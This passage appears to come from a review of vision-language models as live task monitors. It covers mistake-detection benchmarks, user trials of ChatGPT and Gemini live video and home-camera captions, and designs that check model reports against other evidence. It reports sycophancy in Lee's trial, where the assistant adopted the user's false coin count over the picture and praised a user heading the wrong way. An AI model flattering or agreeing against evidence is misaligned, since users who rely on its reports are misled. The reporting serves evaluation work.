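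The mistake results are weaker than they look. A model can rank a pair correctly while answering "no" to both checks. When a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes", the paired versions answered both checks correctly in only 16% to 25% of mistake pairs, compared with 27% to 30% for the versions without paired examples. Nearly all the annotated mistakes in these pairs also come near the end of a step, while the mistake-free partner is still under way. A model could therefore get many pairs right by giving no feedback until a step is nearly over.

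Chen checked for this by comparing mistakes with the ends of mistake-free steps, so that both came at the end of a step. The AUROC was 0.57 to 0.64 for the paired versions he tested and 0.74 for the version without paired examples. The paired training evidently taught the model not to raise alarms while a step is still under way. It did not make the model better at recognising mistakes, and may have made it worse.

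Chen also tested the timestamps as a cue by doubling or halving every time written between the frames of 411 checks, leaving the pictures unchanged. The paired version's AUROC for mistakes was 0.841 with the true times, 0.820 with doubled times and 0.846 with halved ones. For the version without paired examples, it dropped from 0.971 to about 0.80. Both changes made the model answer "yes" more often when nothing needed saying. If it had used the times to measure elapsed time, doubling them should have made "yes" more likely and halving them less likely, so it was probably reacting to spacing that was absent from its training data.

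Chen also replaced each test video with another recording, usually of the same recipe, but kept the instructions and timing. In the one copy of the model he tested, completion accuracy fell from 41.2% to 13.4% and mistake F1 from 0.217 to 0.094. The model mostly waited, and late confirmations rose from 12% to 28% of mistake-free steps. In one case, its confirmation that someone had whisked an egg mixture came 129 seconds after the step's annotated end.

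The swap shows that the model depends on the video, but it doesn't show that paired training caused this. On a separate set of validation videos, the version trained without paired examples also fell sharply, from 23.6% to 8.9%. A stricter swap, which lined up the same step in both recordings, left only 35 confirmed steps to analyse. The confirmation times followed the swapped-in video somewhat more closely than the original, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

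### What the trained model still misses

On Ego-MC-Bench, the paired versions caught only about 18% of the annotated mistakes, and their F1 was not significantly better than the zero-shot model's. In the cooking test, the detection rate varied with the kind of mistake. One copy caught 41% of preparation errors and 36% of measuring errors, but only 3 of 26 timing errors and 1 of 10 temperature errors. Setting an oven 20 degrees too hot may change only a few pixels on a dial, and the food looks normal until later.

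The model also depends on being given the true start of each step. Without it, completion accuracy on the cooking test fell to between 16.4% and 22.3%. Under the same conditions, completion accuracy was 12.6% for LiveMamba, the system published with the cooking dataset, but its mistake F1 was slightly higher, at 0.19.

The margins on the cooking dataset are small as well. They shrank to between −0.028 and +0.029 when the statistical model also used the time the person had taken over earlier steps, which a live assistant could measure. Two of the four copies then fell inside the frontier. The margins on Ego-MC-Bench stayed well above zero. Chen wrote the preprint alone, and the test covers only cooking. He chose the main method of reading out the model's answers after trying two on the test recordings. He reports both, and all four copies also pass the main frontier with the other method.

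### False alarms over repeated checks

Small error rates add up over a cooking step as they do for a pump monitor. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per check)^(number of checks)

In mistake-free cooking steps, Chen measured a false-alarm rate of 7.3% for a model trained with paired examples and 18.3% for one trained without them. A model that checks every five seconds makes 12 checks in a one-minute step. If the false-alarm rate were 7% per check, 58% of such steps would have at least one false alarm. At 18% per check, 91% would.

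The actual losses were smaller. False alarms occurred in 26.5% of mistake-free steps for the first model and 40.8% for the second. This is partly because many steps last less than a minute, so they have fewer than 12 checks, and partly because false alarms come in groups. Averaged over the training runs, the version with paired examples raised 0.56 false alarms per mistake-free step but affected only 26% of those steps, or about two alarms per affected step. The version without paired examples raised about three per affected step.

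Zero-shot Qwen3-VL-2B is the extreme case, because its first false alarm usually comes at the first check. This happened in 83% of the cooking steps where it raised a false alarm and 90% of such steps on Ego-MC-Bench, compared with 0% to 9% for the four paired versions.

Chen's measurements suggest that this happens because the zero-shot model responds to the sight of a person at work, which is in the picture from the start. When asked about a mistake, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.795 if there was no mistake and 0.798 if there was one. With black frames, the no-mistake figure fell to 0.146. When Chen made the step appear up to a minute longer by repeating its first frame, the probability didn't rise.

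The best way to reduce false alarms depends on when they occur. If errors were independent from one check to the next, asking every ten seconds instead of every five would prevent many false alarms. Asking less often would help little if the model gives a false alarm on the first check, because there will always be a first check. Fixing that requires different training or a different question. Testers can distinguish these cases by recording when the first false alarm occurs in each step, as well as how many there are.

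### Why results on mistake detection disagree

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-Shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) is much more positive about vision-language models (VLMs). Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) describe the method, ZeProM, in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*. It gives a single model the complete recording and the ordered list of recipe steps, with no additional training. The model divides the video into steps, explains any errors and lists the steps that the person left out.

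A system that has the complete recording can use later events to judge an earlier step. If someone pours water into the wrong bowl and then moves it to the right one, the second action shows that the first was a mistake. An assistant that has to speak while the person is pouring doesn't have that evidence. A system can therefore do well on complete recordings and still do poorly at live checks.

Feldman and colleagues tested a version of the task that lies between the two. They used EgoPER, a collection of 389 first-person videos of people preparing five simple dishes and drinks. Their model starts with five seconds of video and gets five more each time it outputs that no action is complete. Once an action has ended, the model names the step, gives its start and end times, and labels it as correct or as one of several kinds of deviation. It has no access to later footage, but it doesn't have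 to label an action still in progress.

A Qwen3.8-27B model trained to produce all of this in one answer scored 84.1%. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for normal actions and one for errors. An action counts only if the overlap between its predicted and annotated times is at least half of their combined span. A version that split the work among three separately trained models scored 80.7%.

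The same model without training scored 8.9%, but this is weak evidence that it can't recognise mistakes. In the test set, 621 of the 694 annotated actions are normal. A model that located every action correctly and called them all normal would score about 47%. The untrained model listed every step that people had skipped, but it also listed as skipped a great many that they had carried out. It must have failed to find most of the actions, which explains why it scored so much lower.

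Training on mistakes probably explains much of the 84.1%. EgoPER's standard training set contains only videos without errors, so Feldman and colleagues moved 148 of the 173 videos with errors into their training and validation sets. Their test videos show the same five recipes as the training videos. F1 was highest, at 86.2%, for actions done differently from the instructions, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon. It was 56.4% for actions that failed to achieve their purpose, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl, but that figure is rough because the test set has only 19 of them.

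*EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses clips of single steps, so models don't have to find the steps themselves. The clips come from recordings of cooking, handicrafts, tent pitching and toy assembly. In the multiple-choice part, the model receives the clip, the name of the step and the full procedure, and must either answer that the step is correct or choose one of eight types of error. The researchers tested models released up to 2025, mostly with 8 to 32 frames per clip.

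GPT-4o had the best F1 of the models, 20.8%, compared with 73.1% for people. About 71% of the clips show a correct step, so answering "correct" every time would have beaten the most accurate model, which scored 66.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled nearly every clip an error, so its recall was 97.4% but it recognised only 5.8% of the correct steps.

These F1 scores make error detection look somewhat worse than it was, because much of the low F1 comes from confusing one type of error with another. The published figures are consistent only if a detected error labeled with the wrong type counts as a false alarm. On that reading, GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong in about half of the clips with errors and accepted 75% of the clips without errors, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.63, which is still poor.

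The studies differ in what the model receives and how often it has to answer.

| Study or benchmark | Video available for a judgement | Does the model know which step it is judging? | Judgements per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozsoy and colleagues | Complete recording | No, it has the full list | One |
| Feldman and colleagues | Up to the end of the action, or a few seconds later | No, it has the full list | One |
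| Li and colleagues (*EgoErrorVQA*) | A clip of the step | Yes | One |
| Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, Ego-MC-Bench | From the start of the step to the check | Yes | One every five seconds |

Part of the disagreement comes from how many times each step is checked. A model that reports mistakes slightly too often loses some credit if it judges each step once, but in Chen's tests it judges each step several times, and a false report at any check can make it fail the step. Timing also matters, because unfinished work often looks like a mistake. For example, when a step involves adding salt to a bowl, missing salt is normal early on and counts as an omission only at the end of the step.

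Identifying the step a person is attempting helps a model judge how it was done, but it isn't enough. When Feldman and colleagues split the work among three models, the one that judged how an action was done had an F1 of 37.5% for failed actions, which rose to 54.5% when the models before it had picked the right step and the right stretch of video. In *EgoErrorVQA*, models had the right step and stretch of video and still did badly. They had not been trained on such mistakes, and their few frames could easily have missed the moment that showed whether the action was done correctly.

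The studies also used different recordings, models and scores, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. A direct test would use one model and one set of recordings, and ask about each step at five-second intervals while it is under way, once when it ends, and once after the whole recording. If the model does well only after the whole recording, it relies on evidence that a live assistant doesn't yet have. If it also does well at the end of each step but not at the five-second checks, the problem is the timing of the questions, and waiting for the person to finish the step would help, except with mistakes that can't be undone.

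## Live trials and complaints from users

People who use live assistants at home ask about whatever is in front of them, and usually nobody else sees the scene that the model got wrong. The public learns about these errors from a few reviews, news stories and forum posts. Such reports can establish that an error occurs in a product on sale and show what it looks like, often with the assistant's exact words. Because nobody counted the correct answers, the reports can't show how often the error occurs.

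People also report failures more readily than uneventful use. Suppose a million home cameras each send ten descriptions a day, and one description in 100,000 is absurd. That makes a hundred absurd descriptions a day, enough for many news stories, even though the system is nearly always right. But users report only the errors they notice, and someone who can't see the scene has little chance of catching a wrong description. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video for everyday tasks. Researchers who watch people use an assistant may find errors that would never lead to a complaint.

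### Coins, quarters and a missing book

OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in December 2024. A few weeks later, Timothy B. Lee tested the feature, which ran on GPT-4o, and published the results in his newsletter, Understanding AI, as *ChatGPT gets confused easily in Advanced Voice Mode*.

Lee showed the model three coins, which it counted correctly. He said he was adding one coin but added two, and the model answered four. He then said he was adding one more but added three, and it answered five, though eight were in view. When he asked it to look again, it answered eight, so poor vision doesn't explain the earlier mistakes. Both wrong answers are what the model would get by adding the number Lee stated to its previous count, without using the picture. This is sycophancy, which REVEAL measured on a larger scale.

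In another session, Lee removed quarters from a desk and understated how many he was taking. When the desk was empty, he told the model so, but it answered twice that it still saw six. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain why it rejected this correction, because what Lee said now matched the picture. Lee's explanation is that the model was keeping its answers consistent with its earlier count, which was part of the conversation. It could also have been answering from an old frame, if six quarters had been in view at some point.

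The model also reported an object before the camera showed it. Lee asked it to find a book, *The Master Switch*, on his shelves. The model reported a black spine with red text, which matched neither his copy nor any book then in view. Lee had made no false claim, and the model had not seen the book earlier. It then correctly named five books as he pointed to them, but wrongly said *The Master Switch* was beside each one.

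These errors need different remedies. Leaving the number out of the question would have removed the false cue about the coins, and starting a new conversation would have removed the old count of quarters. Neither change would necessarily have kept the model from inventing the book.

Lee also asked the model to stop him when he held up a toy shark. It didn't respond when the shark appeared, but afterwards it listed all the animals in the right order, including the shark. He concluded that the app was designed to speak only after the user spoke.

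The model's reports of progress were also poor. Lee asked for directions to a room on the same floor, went down the stairs instead, and asked whether he was going the right way. The model told him he was doing great. In an office building, he looked for room 30 while walking from room 28 to room 24. The model read the door signs and correctly reported that the numbers were falling, but told him to keep going. When he described the same situation in text, ChatGPT correctly answered that he should turn round.

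Lee was looking for weaknesses and doesn't give the number of attempts, so his trial provides no error rates. He expected later versions to improve. But OpenAI's next voice models, launched in July 2026, didn't support video, and users who wanted it had to return to the older voice modes (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes the previous voice mode as based on a model from the GPT-4o era. After the launch, a ChatGPT user who pointed a live camera at a pump was therefore probably still using the generation of model that Lee had tested.

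### Furniture, a sink and a record player

Reviews of Gemini Live, Google's equivalent, are often favourable. In Android Authority's *I used Gemini Live instead of the IKEA manual* (2025), Adamya Sharma pointed her phone at the parts of a chest of drawers and the first few steps of the manual. Gemini helped her sort and assemble the parts, and she was pleased with the result. She didn't stage any mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether Gemini would have noticed a drawer rail facing the wrong way.

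Sharma also had a bathroom shelf whose suction cups kept coming off a textured wall. Gemini identified the cups from the camera and gave basic suggestions, such as trying another place. ChatGPT, which had only her written description, suggested sticky pads to even out the surface, and she found that more useful. She believed that ChatGPT had no camera mode, although Lee had tested that mode months earlier. Useful repair advice can therefore come from a written description alone.

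It is hard to tell whether a successful repair depended on the camera. In *How well Gemini Live performs in everyday life*, Michelle Brändle (2025) deliberately set her record player to the wrong speed, told Gemini that the record was turning too fast and asked why. Gemini first suggested a loose or worn belt. After she showed it that the belt was fine, it correctly suggested checking the speed switch. But these are the usual causes of a fast record player, so a model could list them without a picture. Brändle describes the wrong setting as obvious and notes that Gemini recognised it only later. Gemini also advised her to put a cutlery tray in a drawer that already had one.

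In Android Authority's *I asked Gemini for plumbing help, and I've never felt handier* (2025), Ryan Haines repaired a leaking sink with Gemini's help, using voice, text and photos. He found the leak himself by running the tap and watching for drips. FixBot, a repair chatbot from iFixit, also works from conversation and photos. When The Verge tried it on a Nintendo 64 console that wouldn't close, it first wrongly suggested that buttons or springs had come loose. After another exchange, it suggested lining up the power button with its switch, which solved the problem.

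The record player is the closest of these cases to a live assistant finding a real fault. None of them documents an assistant noticing, from the live picture alone, a fault the user hadn't mentioned, possibly because reviewers rarely test for it. Google's *Here's how to ask Gemini Live for help with anything you see* (Lanquist, 2026) nonetheless invites people to point the camera at an object and ask for step-by-step repair instructions.

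During the keynote at Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, the Live AI feature in the company's smart glasses told the chef Jack Mancuso that he had completed a step nobody had carried out. Mancuso had asked it for help with a steak sauce. According to the transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference*, he interrupted its list of ingredients to ask what to do first. The assistant answered that he had already combined the base ingredients and should grate a pear. He asked again and got much the same answer.

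Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, later explained that the chef's spoken command had started Live AI on every pair of the glasses in the building and overloaded a server. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) points out that the overload doesn't explain the false claim about the ingredients. It suggests that the server may have repeated stored answers from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. The model may instead have treated its own interrupted list of ingredients as a finished step. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

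### The break in the dryer

In December 2025, a Reddit user uploaded a photo of the inside of a broken dryer to Gemini. Gemini said the heating element had a break, according to TechRadar's *I don't understand how this happens*. The user couldn't find the break and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned a picture with an arrow and a broken coil that wasn't in the original photo.

Part of the explanation is that such systems edit a picture by generating the whole image again instead of drawing an arrow on the old one, so a request to mark a break can produce a picture of one. That doesn't explain Gemini's earlier statement, which was about the unedited photo. The owner had asked what was wrong with a dryer that really was broken, which invited an answer that named a fault.

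This was a still photo, so the case isn't evidence about live feeds. TechRadar doesn't report what a repairer found, and the element may have had a fault that the photo didn't show. The edited picture isn't evidence for or against a fault, so anyone who receives a picture like it should look for the fault in the original.

### Brake lights, bears and the evening summary

Home-security cameras provide more evidence about invented events, because some now send written descriptions all day. These may not cover everything in the feed. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that Gemini describes recorded camera events. Owners can recognise a false description by playing the clip, but they may never learn of an event the camera didn't record.

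*Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times in May 2026, describes several false reports from home cameras. A Wyze camera in Houston repeatedly reported that a neighbour's house was on fire after recording a car's red brake lights in the dark. It also reported a tornado after recording a funnel-shaped reflection in the window. A Ring camera reported a raccoon as a bear. A Blink camera reported a person jumping from a roof when its owner had stood up quickly on her porch.

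These reports were false, but something in the picture evidently prompted them. They also contradict the idea that models always report what usually happens, since brake lights are far more common than house fires. A model that relied more on what usually happens would have made fewer of these errors, but it might have missed a real fire.

Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby replied that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with user feedback, but that the models still have billions of situations to learn. A spokesman for Ring, which Amazon owns, acknowledged that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. He said that the company uses customer feedback to refine its model, and that customers like knowing when a package or a family member arrives. He also said that more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, but didn't disclose how many customers use the AI descriptions.

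For *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, a Verge review from around Halloween 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy let Google's Gemini for Home describe footage from several cameras for 72 hours. She found the immediate alerts mostly accurate, with two major errors. Gemini mistook her dog for a fox, and it described anyone who approached a package on her doorstep as delivering it. Some descriptions also left out or misidentified important details. When she waved a large knife at the camera, the alerts mentioned chopping or carving but no knife. Her husband's shotgun was described as a garden tool.

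The daily summaries were worse, though she estimated that they were about 80% correct. One described her daughter greeting trick-or-treaters with her, but her daughter wasn't home. Another added other people to an evening that she and her husband had spent alone. A third reported the delivery of a pizza oven that she was taking away. According to Tuohy, the system had turned accurate descriptions into a false story. If so, some of these errors arose when it wrote the summary, not when it interpreted the footage. A monitor that keeps its older footage only as text could make the same kind of error.

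Google warns in the app that Gemini may make mistakes, and it puts short clips under each summary so users can check it. Tuohy asked Google whether it leaves out weapons on purpose, but her article includes no answer. 9to5Google also found the individual descriptions very useful and the daily summary unreliable.

### When a photo works and the live feed doesn't

Some users get worse answers from a live interface than from a still picture sent to the same company's ordinary model. Brändle found that Gemini Live sometimes recognised nothing through the camera or hallucinated objects, and that an existing photo worked more reliably. BryantL, a developer, reports a similar problem in *Large discrepancy between image analysis using gemini vs gemini live api*, on Google's developer forum, after sending the same screenshot and spoken instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to the preview version of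 the live model. The ordinary model correctly read the names of chat rooms and of an app in development. The live model's answers were wholly or partly wrong, although it could often tell which programs were in which parts of the screen.

Low resolution would produce this pattern. If the live service shrank a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide to the 768 pixels Google recommends, letters 12 pixels high would shrink to about 5 pixels. Large windows would still be recognisable, but the text would be hard to read. The developer also suspected that the service was distorting the image. The forum's reply was that the problem didn't occur in Google's own test environment, so the fault may have been in the developer's software or in the library connecting it to the service.

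The two models also differed, and a live model may be smaller or older, or have less time to reason. Frames could also go missing on the way. A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

- Shrink the screenshot to 768 pixels and send it to the ordinary model. If that model now misreads the text too, resolution is a likely cause.
- Ask the live model the same question without an image. If it still lists chat rooms, some of its earlier answers may not have come from the screenshot either.
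- Describe the screen in words to both models and ask a question that requires reasoning. If the live model does worse, the picture isn't the whole problem.

### A test to run on the stalled pump

A reader with a small pump and a phone can run a more informative test than most of these trials. The pump needs a white mark on its shaft and a pause function that leaves the power light on. If the camera software sends one frame a second, 20 turns a minute is a good speed, because the mark moves a third of a turn between frames. The phone should be on a stand, with the shaft large in the picture. Live assistants also receive sound, so a second pump should run off camera throughout the test, because the first pump's hum could otherwise reveal whether the shaft is turning.

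The main test has two states, running and stalled, and the tester always asks, "Is the white mark on the shaft turning?" In a third of the conversations, the tester asks only that. In another third, the tester first says, "It's running fine, I just checked," and in the rest, "It has stalled." Ten conversations for each combination of state and opening make 60. The tester shuffles 60 cards to set the order, starts a new conversation each time, and keeps both hands out of the picture. In some extra runs, the tester could ask whether the mark is standing still, which would reveal a bias towards the word "yes".

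The results might look like these invented figures, which give the number of "yes" answers out of ten.

| What the tester says before the question | Pump running | Pump stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 4 |
| "It's running fine, I just checked" | 10 | 7 |
| "It has stalled" | 6 | 1 |

Two differences summarise the table:

effect of the pump = share of "yes" answers when it is running − share when it is stalled

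effect of the claim = share of "yes" answers after "running fine" − share after "stalled"

For a grounded model, the effect of the pump would be close to 1 and the effect of the claim close to 0. In this example they are 0.43 (25/30 − 12/30) and 0.50 (17/20 − 7/20). Both clearly have an effect, but 60 conversations are too few to tell which effect is larger. Even a perfect score is uncertain when the sample is small. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 26% after ten correct answers out of ten, and as high as 14% after twenty out of twenty.

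Some extra runs test for the other errors in Lee's trial:

- **Resisting correction.** Ask about the running pump, pause it, wait 40 seconds and ask again in the same conversation. In other runs, let the assistant receive the same sequence but ask only after the stall. If it does worse when it has already answered once, the earlier answer is probably misleading it. If it does badly in both, start some new conversations after the stall to find out whether older frames are the cause.
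- **Staying silent.** Say "Tell me when it stops", and pause the pump at a random moment in ten runs. Leave it running in ten others of the same length to count false alarms.
- **Inventing a view.** Cover the lens and ask the usual question ten times. The correct answer is that the picture doesn't show the pump.

Before each question, the tester should write down the state of the pump. A second phone can film the pump and record the assistant's voice, which preserves the exact wording and the times of the stall, the question and the answer. The notes should also include the date, the app version and the model name, if the app displays it. The tester should decide beforehand how to count an answer such as "it appears to be running", and keep every run, even if it was uneventful or the app lost its connection.

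The second phone's video can also help explain a poor result. The tester can take three frames from it, one second apart, and upload them to the same company's ordinary chat model with the same question. If that model answers correctly and the live assistant didn't, three still pictures were enough to show the motion, and the tester should look for the cause in the live model or in the frames it received.

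## Checking the camera report against other evidence

Before asking the model, a tester on the pump bench writes down whether the pump is running. In ordinary use nobody has that record, so a user needs another way to check the model's report. Some developers withhold the expected answer from the model, some store the state of the task outside the model, and some add other sensors or simpler detectors. These checks catch some false reports, but they also reject some true ones.

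### A monitor that doesn't know the command

A model that has received the command "put the cup on the tray" can predict from it what the next picture should show. Shi, Huai and colleagues removed that cue in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026). In their system, OmniAct, a planning model sends commands to a robot. After each physical action, a second model starts with an empty context and receives only frames from before, during and after the action, without the command, the task history or the planner's reasoning. Its instructions are to list which objects moved, which stayed in place and what is unclear, and not to infer what should have happened.

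The planner then compares this list with its command. Its prompt instructs it to treat past commands as attempts, and to rely on the visible changes if the two conflict. If an empty gripper makes the motion of placing a cup, the second model has no information suggesting that a cup is on the tray. It should list the cup as still on the table, and the planner should try again.

Shi and colleagues tested four models as the monitor on 20 recordings of a robot arm moving objects, half of them failures. In some of the failures, a person had removed the object partway through. None of the models accepted a failure as a success. Qwen3.6-Flash rejected one of the ten successes, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B each rejected two, and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected four. Qwen3-VL-30B took about half a second on local hardware, while Gemini took nearly 12 seconds over the internet.

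With only ten failures, the true rate of false successes could be as high as 26%. It is also unclear how closely the test matched the design, because the models had to judge whether the robot had reached the expected state, and a model that isn't given the command can't know that state unless the tester supplies it. Above all, Shi and colleagues didn't test the same monitor with the command included, so their result doesn't show how much withholding the command helped.

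### Before-and-after pictures with the instruction

In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026), a robot holds an aluminium frame while a person bolts it together and gives instructions such as "move a little more to the left". A vision-language model chooses a new grip from a list. One check compares the choice with the instruction before the robot moves. After the move, another check receives the instruction and pictures from before and after, and answers yes or no. After a "no", the model chooses again, and after three in a row the task ends as a failure.

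The researchers ran 100 simulated adjustments for each combination of checks switched on or off. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Checks in use | o4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 87 |
| Before the move only | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| After the move only | 61 | 100 | 83 |
| Both | 72 | 100 | 94 |

The picture check seriously hurt o4-mini's performance. It often marked correct moves as failures because a small shift of the grip was hard to see in the two pictures. Also, o4-mini made the right move 94% of the time without any checks, so in every 100 moves there were only about six failures to catch and 94 successes that the check could wrongly reject. The fastest model's gain from 89% to 94% is small enough to be chance.

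The check did recognise all ten test cases in which the pictures showed no movement. It seems to be good at detecting that nothing happened but poor at confirming a small change. On the real robot, the frame adjustments succeeded in 10 of 15 trials. Kato and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the arm hiding part of the frame, sometimes made worse by changes in lighting. They also point out that the software replaces the "before" picture after each failed attempt, so the model may no longer be able to tell where the frame started. Keeping the first picture would be an easy improvement.

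Both studies found monitors that rejected real successes. Kato and colleagues' result suggests that giving a model the command doesn't always lead it to approve the outcome, but their task involved much smaller changes than moving a bottle into a basket. A fair comparison would give the same model the same frames with no command, the true command and a false one. If the verdict follows the command, the command is misleading the model.

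A model that isn't given the command doesn't know the task, so it may leave out the detail that matters. If asked what changed on the pump bench, it might describe a hand reaching for a notebook and not mention the shaft. A neutral question about the shaft would prompt the model to describe it without suggesting an answer.

### Keeping the state of the task outside the model

When a picture shows an empty gripper, the robot may have placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *VLM-DEWM* that models without a record of earlier steps consistently mistook a slipped part for a placed one and went on to the next step.

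The system keeps the record in a database, which stores each object's position and the uncertainty of that position, relations such as "the gear is on the table", and what the robot is doing, such as holding the gear. Before each action, the model must write out the action, the assumed facts and the expected result. Software compares the assumed facts with the database and blocks the action if they conflict.

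When the robot picks up a gear, the database replaces "gear on table" with "robot holds gear". It keeps the change only if the robot's controller confirms the action from its force readings and a new picture shows the gear moving with the gripper. After the robot places a part, the part must lie still in the right spot. After it inserts one part into another, the two must be in the right position relative to each other. If a condition isn't met, the software restores the earlier entries, and the model receives a list of differences between the expected and observed states.

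If the gear slips out of the gripper on the way to the shaft, the database still contains "robot holds gear", and the robot hasn't placed anything. An empty gripper therefore means the robot has lost the gear. Restoring the old database entries doesn't put the gear back on the table, so the system also has to look for it.

Tang and colleagues ran 60 trials on a real robot arm and caused a slip, an obstacle or a moved target in 20 of them. The system completed 57 of the 60 trials (95%). The abstract calls this a 95% recovery rate, but that figure probably includes the 40 undisturbed trials. The system found the right cause in 17 of the 20 disturbed trials, six times on the first attempt and 11 times after several. If the three failed trials were the three without a correct diagnosis, the recovery rate was 85%.

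The three alternative systems completed no trials. Missing records can't easily explain that, because two-thirds of the trials had no induced failure. Either the alternatives were tested only on trials with induced failures, or they had other problems with the task. In a more informative comparison, the researchers removed only the record of what the robot was doing from the full system, and its success rate over 20 trials fell from 95% to 55%. Those trials included six slips and three perception errors, and the reduced system succeeded in 11, so it probably failed whenever something went wrong and succeeded otherwise.

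A simulated exploration task tested memory more directly. The system's memory held the correct state for 93% of objects out of view, compared with 56% for another system with a memory. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and positions, so these figures measure the system's memory but not its vision.

The database can also preserve errors. Tang and colleagues give the example of perception software that merges two red cubes into one. The database then lists a single cube, and later steps rely on that entry. On the pump bench, an entry that reads only "pump running" would be no better than an old caption. An entry such as "shaft turning, seen by camera at 14:04:10" at least includes a time, so software can reject it when it is too old.

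### What joint readings reveal

A robot already has readings from its joints, and these might expose a failure that the camera misses. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, used a simulator to measure how many false successes these readings reveal. A two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the object's friction and starting position so that some attempts failed naturally, then kept 500 attempts at each task that the robot's own simple check had labelled successful, but 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed.

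He then trained two detectors on some of these attempts and tested them on others. One received 39 summary statistics on the speed of the arm's joints. The other received three numbers from the final picture: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint readings | 97% | 98% |
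| Cube transfer | Final picture | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint readings | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Final picture | 94% | 99% |

Bedi attributes the difference to the load on the arm. A failed transfer changes that load and therefore how the arm moves, whereas a peg that ends up beside its socket may barely affect the joints.

He warns that even the joint results are too optimistic. In one part of the cube task, the average reading was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The detector could use this difference because the simulator had no sensor noise. Noise in a real robot's sensors would hide it. In the peg task, the program controlling the arm knew the peg's true position and adjusted to it, which left clues in the joint readings that another controller might not leave.

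The picture results need similar caution, because the detector isn't a vision-language model and it got exact measurements from clean computer-generated pictures of scenes like those it had trained on. The results show that the final picture contained enough information to judge the insertion, but a vision-language model may not extract it. In FailBench, vision-language models did little better than chance on real assembly recordings.

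### A cheap detector in front of the model

Developers have also combined pictures with data from machines and other kinds of cameras. *LLM-3D Print* (2024) describes a system in which a language model examines pictures of a 3D print after each layer and queries the printer for settings that might explain a defect. Chemist Eye, a later safety monitor for automated chemistry laboratories, uses depth and infrared cameras as well as ordinary ones. An infrared camera can detect a hot surface that looks normal in an ordinary picture.

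Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) built *AEGIS*, a monitor for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids with a pipette. More expensive machines measure the pressure in each pipette as it draws up and releases liquid. The OT-2 has no such sensor and reports nothing if it dispenses only half the liquid. AEGIS adds an ordinary webcam, a small detector that runs on every well (one of the small compartments of a laboratory plate), and a vision-language model that checks only the unusual wells.

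For each well, the software takes four pictures of the pipette tip: drawing up liquid, moving, dispensing and afterwards. The small detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of examples varies. Setty and colleagues fitted it to pictures of 26 normal wells. It rebuilds each new set of pictures from 15 of these patterns and measures what it couldn't reproduce:

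unusualness = sum of (actual pixel value − rebuilt pixel value)²

A tip that still holds liquid after dispensing should give a high value. Lighting and camera position also affect this value, so the software uses the first six wells of each run to set a normal range. Wells inside the range pass without further checks. For the others, Claude Opus 4.7 receives the four pictures and judges them from three points of view in a single call. One "fail" pauses the robot, and only the vision-language model can trigger a pause.

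In a test on recorded wells, the small detector alone caught 23 of 36 faults and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Its F1 was 0.71, but flagging every well would have scored 0.88 because most of the test wells contained faults. The detector's output does carry some information, since it ranked a faulty well above a normal one about 80% of the time, but it is difficult to set a threshold that works on a new plate.

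The team then planted faults on a working robot, with five runs for each condition.

| Fault and liquid | Small detector first | Every well sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | not run |

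Sending every well to the model helped when coloured liquid remained in the tip. It didn't help when the pipette had drawn up nothing, because the tip is also empty after dispensing normally. The fault is visible only in the earlier picture of the tip moving, and the small detector gives that picture the same weight as the others. This explanation is plausible, but with five runs per condition, the difference between three and two catches means little.

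Both arrangements failed with water in the live runs. In the recorded test, the small detector had caught as many faults with water as with red dye (8 of 12 each). Setty and colleagues therefore attribute the live misses to the narrow range of values that passed as normal and to the vision-language model, which gets almost no contrast from clear liquid in a clear tip. The model also caused the only false pause on a normal well, during a water run. Setty and colleagues include the liquid's colour in the prompt because the model might otherwise report red liquid in an empty tip. They thus supply an expected fact to improve the model's judgement, which is the opposite of OmniAct's approach.

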